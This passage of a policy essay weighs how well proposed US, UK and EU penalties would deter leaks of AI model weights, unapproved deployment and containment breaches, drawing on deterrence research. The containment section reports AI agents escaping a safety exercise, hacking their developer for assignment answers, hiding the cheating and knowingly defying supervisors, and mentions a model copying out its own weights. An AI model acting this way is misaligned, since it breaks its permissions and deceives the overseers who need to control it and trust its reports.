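# Sanctions for leaking or deploying dangerous AI models: what deterrence research predicts

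## The conduct, the penalties and the theory of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty. Philosophers have written about it since the eighteenth century, and since the 1960s economists and criminologists have tried to measure it, mostly among thieves, drunk drivers and tax evaders. Legislators and campaigners now want to apply it to the makers of artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban "superintelligence", roughly an AI system that outperforms people at most mental work, and would pause development of the most advanced systems below that level. Violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). By mid-September members of both chambers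 had put forward dozens of measures to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

A long prison sentence deters people only if they know about it, think it might apply to them, and care enough to change what they do. An engineer secretly copying files, a chief executive with a launch date to meet, and a test team that has left a network port open by mistake are in very different positions. So it helps to specify what each might do before asking how the threat of punishment would affect them.

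### Weights, deployment and containment

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the model's output becomes useful. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the largest AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns input into output.

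Model weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's largest class have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, yet the resulting weights fit on storage that one person can carry. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can recall leaked copies, and strangers can keep downloading them after a court jails the leaker, so the threat of punishment has to work before the leak happens.

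Deployment means putting a model into use. Usually the company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the Sanders bill's prohibition covers internal as well as external deployment. The difference matters in practice because AI companies use new models for their own research and software before any customer sees them.

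Containment is the set of barriers around a model during training or testing, such as a closed network, restricted permissions and logs of what the model does. Testers sometimes give a model hacking tools to find out what it can do, and the outside world then depends mostly on these barriers for protection. Sanders's announcement of the bill referred to one failure of containment, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find the answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

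### Who can do what

Unauthorized weight release means copying a model's weights to outsiders or the public without the developer's permission. One person can do it alone. The most likely culprit is an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access to the developer's systems, though foreign spies and criminal hackers also want the weights. Release is nearly always deliberate, because getting a frontier model's weights past a company's security takes planning, and the person who does it knows they belong to the developer. Someone could still upload the wrong folder to a public site by accident.

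Many developers publish model weights on purpose, so publication is a leak only when the developer has not authorized it. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" to the way a developer deploys the model, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act treats unauthorized "exfiltration" of weights, meaning the removal of the files from the developer's systems, as a "critical safety incident".

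Unsanctioned deployment is putting a model into use without an approval that the law or the company's own rules require, or against an order. For a commercial product, this takes executives, usually advised by lawyers, and the decision leaves records of meetings and messages. A research team, however, can start using a model for its own work without involving the board. The executives know they are launching a product, but they may dispute whether the model needed approval, or whether its abilities crossed a legal line that nobody has measured before. The company collects the revenue, while the penalty may fall on the company, on the executives personally, or on both.

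A containment breach occurs when a model, or the people running it, goes beyond the closed environment set for training or testing. The people most directly involved are test teams and the engineers who maintain the computing infrastructure. Most breaches are unintended. For example, a tester grants a permission the model should not have, or a supposedly sealed machine turns out to have a route to the internet, and the model then leaves the environment on its own. No one profits from the breach itself, although a company may well profit from the haste that made it likely.

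These acts can overlap. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server has both broken containment and exfiltrated weights, and the FRONTIER Act's wording on exfiltration does not require a human to take them.

Some of the three kinds of conduct are accidental much more often than others, so a law's effect depends heavily on the state of mind it requires. A person acts *intentionally* when the result is their aim, and *willfully*, in most American criminal statutes, when they also know the conduct is unlawful. *Recklessness* usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. *Negligence* means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Some civil penalties require none of these states of mind and apply to any failure to comply.

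### The theory, from Beccaria to Becker

Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist, set out the main ideas of deterrence theory in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which attacked the torture and executions of the time. Beccaria argued that a punishment deters once the harm it inflicts outweighs the advantage of the crime, and that any cruelty beyond that is useless. Beccaria also thought that a mild but certain punishment would impress people more than a terrible one they hoped to escape, and that punishment should come quickly so that people connect it with the crime.

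Jeremy Bentham turned this into a set of rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The punishment must outweigh the "profit" of the offense, which includes any pleasure or advantage the offender expects, not only money. If punishment is uncertain or slow, the legislator must make it larger to compensate. If a person could commit either of two offenses, the penalty for the graver one must be high enough to make the lesser one preferable. Economists call this last idea marginal deterrence. If a law punishes every offense at the maximum, an offender has no reason to stop at a lesser one. Bentham also listed cases in which punishment is pointless, including unintentional acts.

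The modern version comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose article "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" appeared in 1968. Becker treated offending as a gamble. With probability p the authorities catch and punish the offender, who keeps the gain Y but suffers a punishment f, converted into money. With probability 1 − p the offender simply keeps Y. If U stands for how much the person values any given outcome, the expected value of offending is

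EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, U is the amount itself, and the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. If G is the gain from the offense beyond the person's best lawful alternative, and S is the full loss the punishment imposes on that person, then the person offends when G is greater than p × S.

Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $3 million for a copy of a model's weights, and the engineer would pay $10 million to avoid the prison term for the theft. The engineer goes ahead if the chance of punishment is below 30%. If the legislature doubles the sentence and the engineer feels it as twice as bad, that threshold drops to 15%. If instead the sentence stays the same but better logging at the company raises the true chance of punishment from 10% to 35%, the engineer declines. In this arithmetic, a legislature can freely substitute a harsher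 sentence for a higher chance of punishment, or the reverse.

Becker showed that whether certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Raising the probability of punishment, p, by 1% reduces the value of offending in proportion to p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. Raising the size of the punishment, f, by 1% reduces it in proportion to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′(Y − f) is the value of one more dollar to a person who has already been punished. The two effects are equal when every dollar counts the same. The first is larger when the person enjoys risk, and smaller when the person fears it. Most of the field evidence supports Beccaria's preference for certainty, but the model doesn't predict it without a further assumption, such as a taste for gambling or some feature of how people think about distant and unlikely events.

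Becker concluded that a government that wants a given amount of deterrence cheaply should set high fines and catch few people, because investigators and courts are expensive while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Prison weakens the argument because it costs money too. Still, the conclusion tempts lawmakers, who can easily write a 20-year sentence into a bill but can't set the detection rate by passing a law.

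Researchers name three parts of this model, each of which can fail independently. *Certainty* is p, the probability that an offender is caught and punished. Someone has to notice the offense, work out who did it, and prove it in court. If each of those steps succeeds half the time, certainty is one in eight. Most of the evidence concerns the steps up to arrest. *Severity* is the size of the penalty, in years or in money. *Celerity* is how soon punishment follows the act, and it can be modeled simply by discounting S for delay. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year gives a penalty five years away about 62% of the weight of an immediate one.

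Would-be offenders act on *perceived risk*, which is what they believe about the certainty and severity of punishment, rather than on the true figures. An engineer who wrongly thinks that the company logs every file transfer is deterred anyway. A new statute does not deter an engineer who has never heard of it.

Offenders may also face *informal sanctions*, which no court imposes, such as the loss of their career, reputation and friends. These add a second term, so a person offends only when G exceeds p × S + q × I, where I is the size of the informal loss and q is the chance that colleagues or the employer find out. Since an employer can dismiss someone on evidence too weak for a conviction, q is normally higher than p. For a well-paid researcher in a small field, the informal loss may be larger than many of the fines below.

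The model fits some offenders badly. G can be moral as well as financial, but a person who believes that a leak will save lives may count a trial as part of the gain. Punishment that offenders or their supporters see as unjust can increase offending, an effect called backlash, which G > p × S does not account for. A company cannot be imprisoned, and it cannot lose more than it owns, so fines above that amount add no deterrence. A test team that breaks containment by accident did not weigh a gain against a penalty. The threat of a penalty can influence such a team only beforehand, by making it take more care in setting up the test.

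### The penalties on paper

The American proposals have very different sponsors. Sanders and Casar first published their plan as a short summary. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders still described the bill as forthcoming on September 3, and the sponsors introduced the full text on September 23. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the FRONTIER Act, whose House text dates from July 2026. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), concerns only China. The British text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is a draft that the campaign group ControlAI wrote in the form of an Act of Parliament. The table lists these proposals alongside the main existing laws.

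| Law or bill | Conduct | Who is liable | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Building or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed "precursor" trait; breaking the pause | People and companies | Intent or recklessness | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Introduced September 2026 |
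| FRONTIER Act, section 8(m) (US) | Violations under that section, including breach of an emergency order | Developers; individuals for the prison term | Willfulness, for the criminal penalty | Civil: $10 million per violation per day. Criminal: $1 million and 10 years | House bill, July 2026 |
| ControlAI draft, sections 7, 9 and 14 (UK) | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Individuals and organizations | Intent; recklessness is enough for developing | Life in prison; for organizations, the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | Campaign group's draft, May 2026 |
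| Same draft, section 19 | Concealing or falsifying information | Any person | Intent to conceal | 2 years, a fine, or both | As above |
| Same draft, section 30 | Defying an inspection, notice or emergency direction | Any person | No reasonable excuse | 2 years, a fine, or both | As above |
| Hawley's China bill, research offenses (US) | AI research with Chinese entities, or passing research to them | US persons | Intent | $100 million for entities, $1 million for individuals; loss of federal licenses and contracts | Introduced January 2025 |
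| Hawley's China bill, trade offenses (US) | Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | Any person | Willfulness | Export-control penalties: $1 million and 20 years | As above |
| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 (US) | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | Individuals and organizations | Knowing theft, with intent or knowledge that it will benefit that government | 15 years and $5 million; for organizations, the greater of $10 million or three times the secret's value | In force |
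| Trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832 (US) | Stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner | Individuals and organizations | Intent to convert the secret, with intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years and a fine; for organizations, the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report incidents | Large frontier developers | None specified for most duties | $1 million per violation, civil | In force since January 2026 |
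| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar failures | Large frontier developers | None specified for most duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, civil | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models | Model providers | Intent or negligence | The greater of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

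The three American bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. Cappelletti considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass under Republican control anyway. Casar has already turned to a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and called it a priority for the next Congress in an interview that Reason quoted.

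As introduced, the Sanders bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill's pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

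The bill's broadest provision lists six precursor traits, any one of which makes a system unlawful. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason observed that the sponsors' press release attributes both abilities to models already in use, so by their description the bill would outlaw what leading companies build today. Criminal liability also extends to reckless violations. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that companies "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution, and compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

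The FRONTIER Act attaches its prison term to a much more specific offense, willfully defying an emergency order. In such an order, the government would tell a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including weapons assistance and a model's evasion of its developer's control. Someone who willfully defies an order has already received it, which removes most arguments about what they knew. The civil penalty grows with each day of a violation, and at $10 million a day, a single violation that lasted a year would reach $3.65 billion.

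ControlAI's draft has the highest maximum penalty and one of the lowest thresholds for liability. Under section 8, a person acts with "reckless disregard" if they proceed despite a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, or if they fail to give that risk due consideration where a reasonable person would have. Most lawyers would call the latter negligence, and it is punishable by up to life imprisonment. The draft presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved a "precursor skill", such as hacking. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defense to the intentional offense. Section 22 treats anyone partly responsible for another's offense as having committed it, unless they can show that they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps.

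For companies, the draft adds a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an offense continues. It also requires courts to confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved and, as a rule, to destroy them. Confiscation and destruction work even on a developer who isn't deterred by threats. Section 20 of the draft mistakenly ties the fine for ignoring prescribed safety precautions to section 13(7), which contains no offense, instead of section 13(9), where the offense appears.

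None of these proposals appears to make an individual's release of weights an offense in itself. The FRONTIER Act treats exfiltration as an incident and requires large developers to publish a plan for securing their weights and responding to such incidents, but those duties fall on the company that lost the files. ControlAI's draft has no separate offense of releasing weights, though a prosecutor might argue that a leaker recklessly helped someone else to develop superintelligence. The Sanders bill could also apply to a leaker, since anyone holding a copy of a model with a precursor trait would "possess" it. Hawley's bill covers weights that go to China. It would also add its research offenses to the immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, which can lead to deportation, and this matters in a field with many foreign researchers. Other bills are pending, including the U.S. Senate's *Secure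 Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on July 21.

For now, an American prosecutor charging a leaker would turn first to trade-secret law. That law fits an engineer who sells weights to a competitor very well, and one who gives them to a foreign government even better. It is a weaker fit for someone who posts them online for everyone and takes no money, because Section 1832 requires an intent to convert the secret to the *economic* benefit of someone other than the owner. A prosecutor could argue that free access to a model worth billions is an economic benefit to whoever downloads it, and a jury might agree, but Congress wrote the statute with industrial theft in mind.

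Containment breaches get even less direct attention. The FRONTIER Act treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is harmed, while California's SB 53 does so only if it causes death or bodily injury. ControlAI's draft would require the government to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from disclosing accidents. The scheme would protect only people who had taken prescribed precautions.

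Existing laws treat stealing a model's weights differently from launching a dangerous model, and the new bills would change that division. An engineer who steals weights can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. An executive who launches a dangerous model in breach of the company's published safety framework exposes the company to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53, which provides no prison term for the executive.

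## Why the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence

In *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that putting more police on the street consistently deters crime, while adding years to already long sentences has a modest effect at most. Under Becker's model, doubling a sentence deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the chance of punishment, but real offenders mostly don't respond that way.

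In a later book chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim: almost all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the chance of arrest, not the chance of being charged, convicted or sentenced afterward. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, goes a little further and reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Nagin says only that the research does not address laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest. His reading is safer, because hardly anyone has tested the steps after arrest separately.

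Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of some twenty years of economics research, also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) quotes their best guess at the elasticity, which is the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in police numbers, as about −0.4 for violent crime and −0.2 for property crime. A city that hires 10% more officers can therefore expect roughly 4% less violent crime and 2% less property crime. Some of that drop may come from officers locking up people who would have offended again, and Chalfin and McCrary leave open how much. Hiring 10% more officers also doesn't make arrest 10% more likely, so these figures only indirectly measure how people respond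 to the chance of arrest.

### Adding years

Comparing crime rates in states with long and short sentences is a poor test of deterrence. Legislatures often lengthen sentences because crime is rising, and longer sentences reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison, whether or not they deter anyone. Better studies use quirks in the law that expose similar people to very different penalties.

Under California's 1994 "three strikes" law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any third felony, even a minor one. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared released prisoners who had two strikes with others who had stood trial for two strikeable offenses but whose second conviction was for something less. As Lee and McCrary (2009) summarize the result in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, the expected sentence for the next felony rose from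 about 60 months to at least 260, and crime fell by about 20%. Crime therefore fell by less than 1% for every 10% added to the sentence.

Even this may overstate the effect. Roodman (2017) reran the analysis with the original data in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, an evidence review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The people with two strikes had averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, compared with 8.53 in the comparison group, so they might have been rearrested less often anyway. Nearly all of the apparent effect was in drug arrests, and rearrests for the violent and property crimes that the FBI tracks hardly differed between the groups. It's hard to see why a life sentence would deter drug dealing but not burglary, and Roodman thought an imperfect comparison was the more likely explanation.

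In Florida, juvenile courts handle offenses committed before a person turns 18, and the much harsher adult courts handle the rest. Lee and McCrary used records of every felony arrest in the state from 1995 to 2002, with exact dates of birth and offense, to follow young people who already had an arrest record. If adult prison deterred them, their offending should have dropped abruptly at 18. The estimated drop was 1.8%, and the data rule out one of 11% or more. Combining this with a model of how offenders weigh the future, Lee and McCrary concluded that making sentences 10% longer would reduce young people's offending by at most 1.3%.

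Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey to check whether teenagers notice the change, and Nagin describes the results. When young men reached the age at which their state treated them as adults, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Italy. In the summer of 2006, its parliament eased prison overcrowding by suspending up to three years of most prisoners' remaining time. This freed about 22,000 people, more than a third of all prisoners. Anyone who committed a new crime within five years and was sentenced to at least two years for it would also have to serve the suspended time. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same future crime, depending only on when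 they had entered prison.

Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) found that each extra month of suspended time reduced the chance of a return to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points. Roodman converts this to 7.4% fewer convictions for a 10% longer expected sentence. Lee and McCrary note that the effect was smaller after 12 months, about 4.5%. Both figures are many times the Californian estimate.

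Roodman raises two doubts about the Italian result. The people who faced more extra time if they reoffended had also spent less time in prison, so perhaps they behaved better because prison had harmed them less. Roodman thinks this is probably a minor factor, since Italian crime stayed below its earlier level even after the prisons had filled up again. The second doubt is more serious for a new statute. The Italian threat was personal, because the state had just released each of these people early and would make them serve a known number of extra months if they reoffended. A higher maximum sentence in a law that an engineer may have seen mentioned in the news is a much weaker signal. The Italian threat also added at most three years, for people who knew what a year in prison was like.

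### Raising the chance of arrest

On July 18, 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish community center in Buenos Aires. The government responded by posting police around the clock outside the city's Jewish and Muslim institutions. Because the guards' locations had nothing to do with where cars had been stolen, Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) could measure their effect by comparing car thefts block by block in three neighborhoods before and after the change. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75% relative to the rest, but there was no effect one or two blocks away. A later reanalysis by John Donohue and colleagues suggests that some of the thieves may have moved to other streets, in which case the guards reduced citywide thefts by less than the drop on their own blocks.

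Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found a similar pattern in Washington, D.C., where the terrorism alert level rose to "high" and fell again four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly went up by half during the alerts, and crime there fell. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses and intersections, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places.

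In all of these experiments, would-be thieves could see the officers. Nagin calls police in this role sentinels and thinks they account for most of the deterrence from policing, because they discourage people from offending in the first place. The evidence that solving more crimes deters anyone is much weaker. Researchers found no increase in arrests when police responded faster to emergency calls, probably because the offender had usually left by the time anyone called. In an AI company, a system that blocks or flags a large file transfer as it happens resembles a sentinel more than a federal investigation does, since the investigation starts only once the weights are online.

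### Punishing sooner

Beccaria's belief that the speed of punishment deters crime has weaker support than the belief that its certainty does. Nagin points out that even in theory the effect of speed is ambiguous, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may want to get it over with.

The best-known test is HOPE, a probation program that Judge Steven Alm started in Honolulu in 2004. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked a string of failed drug tests and then asked a judge to send the person to prison for years. Under HOPE, every failed test or missed appointment led promptly to a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) ran a randomized trial of the program with about 500 probationers. After a year, 21% of those in HOPE had been arrested again, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

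The Justice Department then funded a larger trial, with about 1,500 probationers at sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found no overall reduction in rearrests, although the sites had followed the Hawaiian model fairly closely. Perhaps Honolulu had something the other sites lacked, such as an unusually committed judge, or perhaps the first result was partly luck. HOPE made punishment more certain as well as faster, so even a successful replication would not have shown that speed was responsible.

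### Why the extra years count for so little

One reason is that when a legislature raises a sentence from 10 years to 20, it adds years 11 to 20, which a person deciding today whether to break the law cares about least.

Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, each year in prison seems 90% as bad as the one before it. The felt cost of a sentence of T years that begins at once, counted in present-day prison years, is

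C(T) = 1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1) = (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Doubling a sentence of length T multiplies its discounted penalty by 1 + δ^T. The penalty doubles for someone who doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 1). For everyone else it less than doubles, and the longer the original sentence, the smaller the proportional increase.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, estimated δ from the Italian pardon. Each additional month of suspended time would discourage released prisoners by the same amount if they cared equally about every year, but by less as the total sentence grew if they cared mostly about the near future. The effect did shrink, in a pattern that implied an average discount factor of 0.74 a year. Other factors, such as an expectation of getting used to prison, could also make the effect shrink, so 0.74 may reflect more than impatience.

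Suppose a person with that discount factor faces a 10% chance of a 10-year sentence. Ten years feel like 3.7, so the expected penalty is about 4.4 months. Raising the sentence to 20 years increases the expected penalty to 4.6 months. Doubling the chance of capture to 20%, with the sentence still at 10 years, increases it to 8.8 months. Even life imprisonment would add less than doubling the chance of capture, because for this person an endless sentence is only about 5% worse than a 10-year one.

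The table gives the same calculation for more patient people. Its last row describes someone who expects AI to transform the world soon.

| Yearly discount factor | 10% chance of 10 years | 10% chance of 20 years | 20% chance of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (average in the Italian pardon) | 4.4 months | 4.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 0.95 (a conventional figure in economics) | 9.6 months | 15.4 months | 19.3 months |
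| 0.99 (highly educated prisoners in the Italian pardon) | 11.5 months | 21.9 months | 22.9 months |
| 0.76 (0.95, with a 20% yearly chance of transformation) | 4.7 months | 5.0 months | 9.4 months |

Doubling the chance of capture always doubles the expected punishment. Whether doubling the sentence does nearly as much depends almost entirely on how patient the offender is. Lee and McCrary's results also suggest that offenders have short time horizons, since they found the tiny change in offending at age 18 hard to reconcile with a discount factor as high as 0.95.

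Many people also don't know what the penalties are. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite a 1968 study for the California Assembly in which only 25% of the general public knew the maximum penalties for various common crimes. Among prisoners the figure was 62%, but they had learned the penalties too late to be deterred from the crimes that first sent them to prison.

Beliefs about the chance of being caught change with experience. Roodman gives an example from H. Laurence Ross's research on drunk driving. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood, and deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably. Then they began climbing back toward the old level. Ross argued that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually discovered how low it was. In 1970 the police carried out one breath test for every two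 million miles driven. A new AI law could also deter people at first, especially if its sponsors advertise the 20-year maximum, and then lose that effect once people in the industry notice that nobody has gone to prison.

Informal sanctions, such as losing a career and friends, also make the chance of being caught matter more, because they follow exposure and don't grow with the sentence. Suppose an engineer who is thinking of selling a model's weights would pay $10 million to avoid prison and $8 million to avoid the informal sanctions. If the chance of prison is 10% and the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected cost is $1 million plus $2.4 million, or $3.4 million, and the engineer would accept an offer of $5 million. If the legislature doubles the sentence and the engineer doesn't discount the added years, the expected cost rises to $4.4 million and the engineer still sells. If the company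 instead doubles both chances by monitoring its systems better, the expected cost rises to $6.8 million and the engineer refuses the offer.

### If the engineer expects AI to change everything soon

Some people who work on AI expect it to transform the world within a few years, for better or worse. Nobody appears to have measured how this belief affects how people respond to criminal penalties, so this part is an inference from the discounting model.

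An engineer might be patient in the ordinary sense, with an annual discount factor of 0.95, but also think that each year brings a 20% chance of a change so great that a prison sentence would stop mattering. Everyone might be dead, for example, or a far richer society might have emptied its prisons. Next year's prison time counts only if the change hasn't happened by then, so the engineer's effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. This engineer would respond to a long sentence almost exactly as the average released Italian prisoner did. Raising the maximum from 10 years to 20 would make the punishment feel about 6% more severe.

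Delay would also matter much more to the engineer who expects upheaval. If investigation, trial and appeals took three years, the penalty would lose 56% of its weight for that engineer, compared with 14% for a person with a discount factor of 0.95. The evidence from the Hawaii program and its replications that faster punishment deters is weak, but those studies did not involve people who doubted that the courts would still be functioning when their case came up.

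People who expect AI to transform the world soon may still fear some penalties. An engineer who believes that the next three years will decide humanity's future may dread spending them in prison, or barred from the field, far more than an ordinary offender would. That engineer might take a prompt one-year sentence, or even a lost security clearance, very seriously and still be indifferent to anything after year five. Someone who expects AI to bring a very long and pleasant life, with the legal system intact, could care about year 15 quite a lot. How much the later years of a sentence deter someone depends on whether that person expects the sentence to outlast the transformation, and colleagues in the same office may disagree about that.

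### Gamblers, and the difference between some prison and none

Discounting is one possible explanation for the pattern, and a preference for risk is another. If most criminals prefer risk, Becker's model predicts that the chance of being caught will appear to matter more in the data than the length of the sentence, however much they discount the future. Which explanation is right matters for AI developers, because a salaried researcher who buys insurance and avoids risk should, according to Becker, respond *more* to the size of the penalty than to the chance of being caught.

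Silvia Mendes, in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, doubts that certainty deters more than severity. Mendes argues that city and state statistics can't directly show whether criminals like risk. Researchers inferred that they do because certainty had the larger estimated effect, but that difference may come from how the researchers built their statistical models. Mendes quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why it should matter whether a criminal faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten.

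Discounting is one answer to Tullock. With an annual discount factor of 0.74, ten years in prison feel like 3.7, so even a risk-neutral person gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years only 37% of the weight of a 1-in-100 chance of one year. Mendes's statistical objection is stronger against the older studies, which compared arrest rates and sentence lengths across many places at once. It does little to weaken the results from Buenos Aires or Florida, where one thing changed abruptly while almost everything else stayed the same.

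Penalties can still matter even if lengthening them has little effect. The studies of severity measure what happens when a sentence that is already long gets longer. Nagin separates this from the absolute effect of a penalty, which is the difference between the existing sentence and no sentence at all. He thinks the evidence fits a pattern in which crime falls steeply over the first months or years of sentence length, then barely changes as sentences get longer.

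Some evidence comes from a randomized trial that David Weisburd and colleagues ran with people who had failed to pay court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail got many of them to pay, even though the jail terms were short. Weisburd's team called this "the miracle of the cells". Punishment was highly certain in that trial, but as Nagin remarks, it also had to be unpleasant.

A cruder test of what happens without enforcement came in September 1944, when the German forces occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply. Fraud was less affected, perhaps because victims of fraud often know who cheated them and because visible patrols had never done much to prevent fraud.

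Some American proposals would lengthen an existing prison threat, while others would create a new one. Trade-secret law already threatens anyone who steals a model's weights for profit with a long prison term, so a 20-year maximum would add little deterrence. The FRONTIER Act's prison term for defying an emergency order would create a personal threat for executives who want to launch a dangerous model, where there was none before. The research on long sentences gives no reason to expect this new threat to fail.

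### From car thieves to engineers

The people in these studies don't much resemble machine-learning engineers. The Florida teenagers all had arrest records, and only 3% of the released Italian prisoners had finished secondary school. Most of them had probably broken the law several times before, and many would again, whereas an insider who leaks a frontier model will most likely do it only once. Studies of employees are a closer match for insiders, but a company deciding whether to launch a product is a different kind of offender from any of these individuals.

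Patience is the most important difference. Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that annual discount factors varied widely between groups of prisoners, from 0.66 for immigrants and 0.70 for drug offenders to 0.92 for people convicted of organizing prostitution and 0.99 for the highly educated. The last figure can't be very reliable, because the sample included so few educated people. But if it is anywhere near right for engineers, doubling a 10-year sentence would make it feel about 90% more severe, which is nearly as much as doubling the chance of capture would add to the expected punishment. Impatience, the best-documented reason why long sentences fail to deter, would then hardly apply to the people the AI bills are aimed at, except those who expect the world to change soon.

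An engineer copying a model's weights also has to plan, which leaves time to look up the penalty, and large employers will probably remind staff of it. This is another reason a severe penalty is more likely to deter the engineer than a teenager looking at an unlocked car. But the engineer will know much less about the chance of being caught than habitual thieves, who learn the odds from their own arrests and those of their friends. There have been hardly any prosecutions for leaking frontier weights, so an engineer has to guess, perhaps from one well-publicized case or from office gossip about what the security team can see.

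Informal sanctions, by contrast, make the chance of being caught matter more, and probably more so than for street offenders. A researcher at a leading AI company may have several million dollars in unvested shares and a reputation among a few thousand people who all know one another. Exposure would destroy most of that on the first day. Detection will therefore probably remain the stronger deterrent for such a person, even if the length of the sentence matters more than it did in Florida or California.

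The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI models than its direction. Chalfin and McCrary's elasticities are averages over millions of crimes, and a city can check them against next year's figures. Unauthorized releases of frontier weights are so rare that no government could tell from the record whether a new law had reduced them by 20% or not at all. A 20% drop in car thefts benefits a city every year, but a 20% lower chance that anyone ever leaks a particular model still leaves 80% of the original risk.

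## How likely an insider at an AI developer is to be caught and punished

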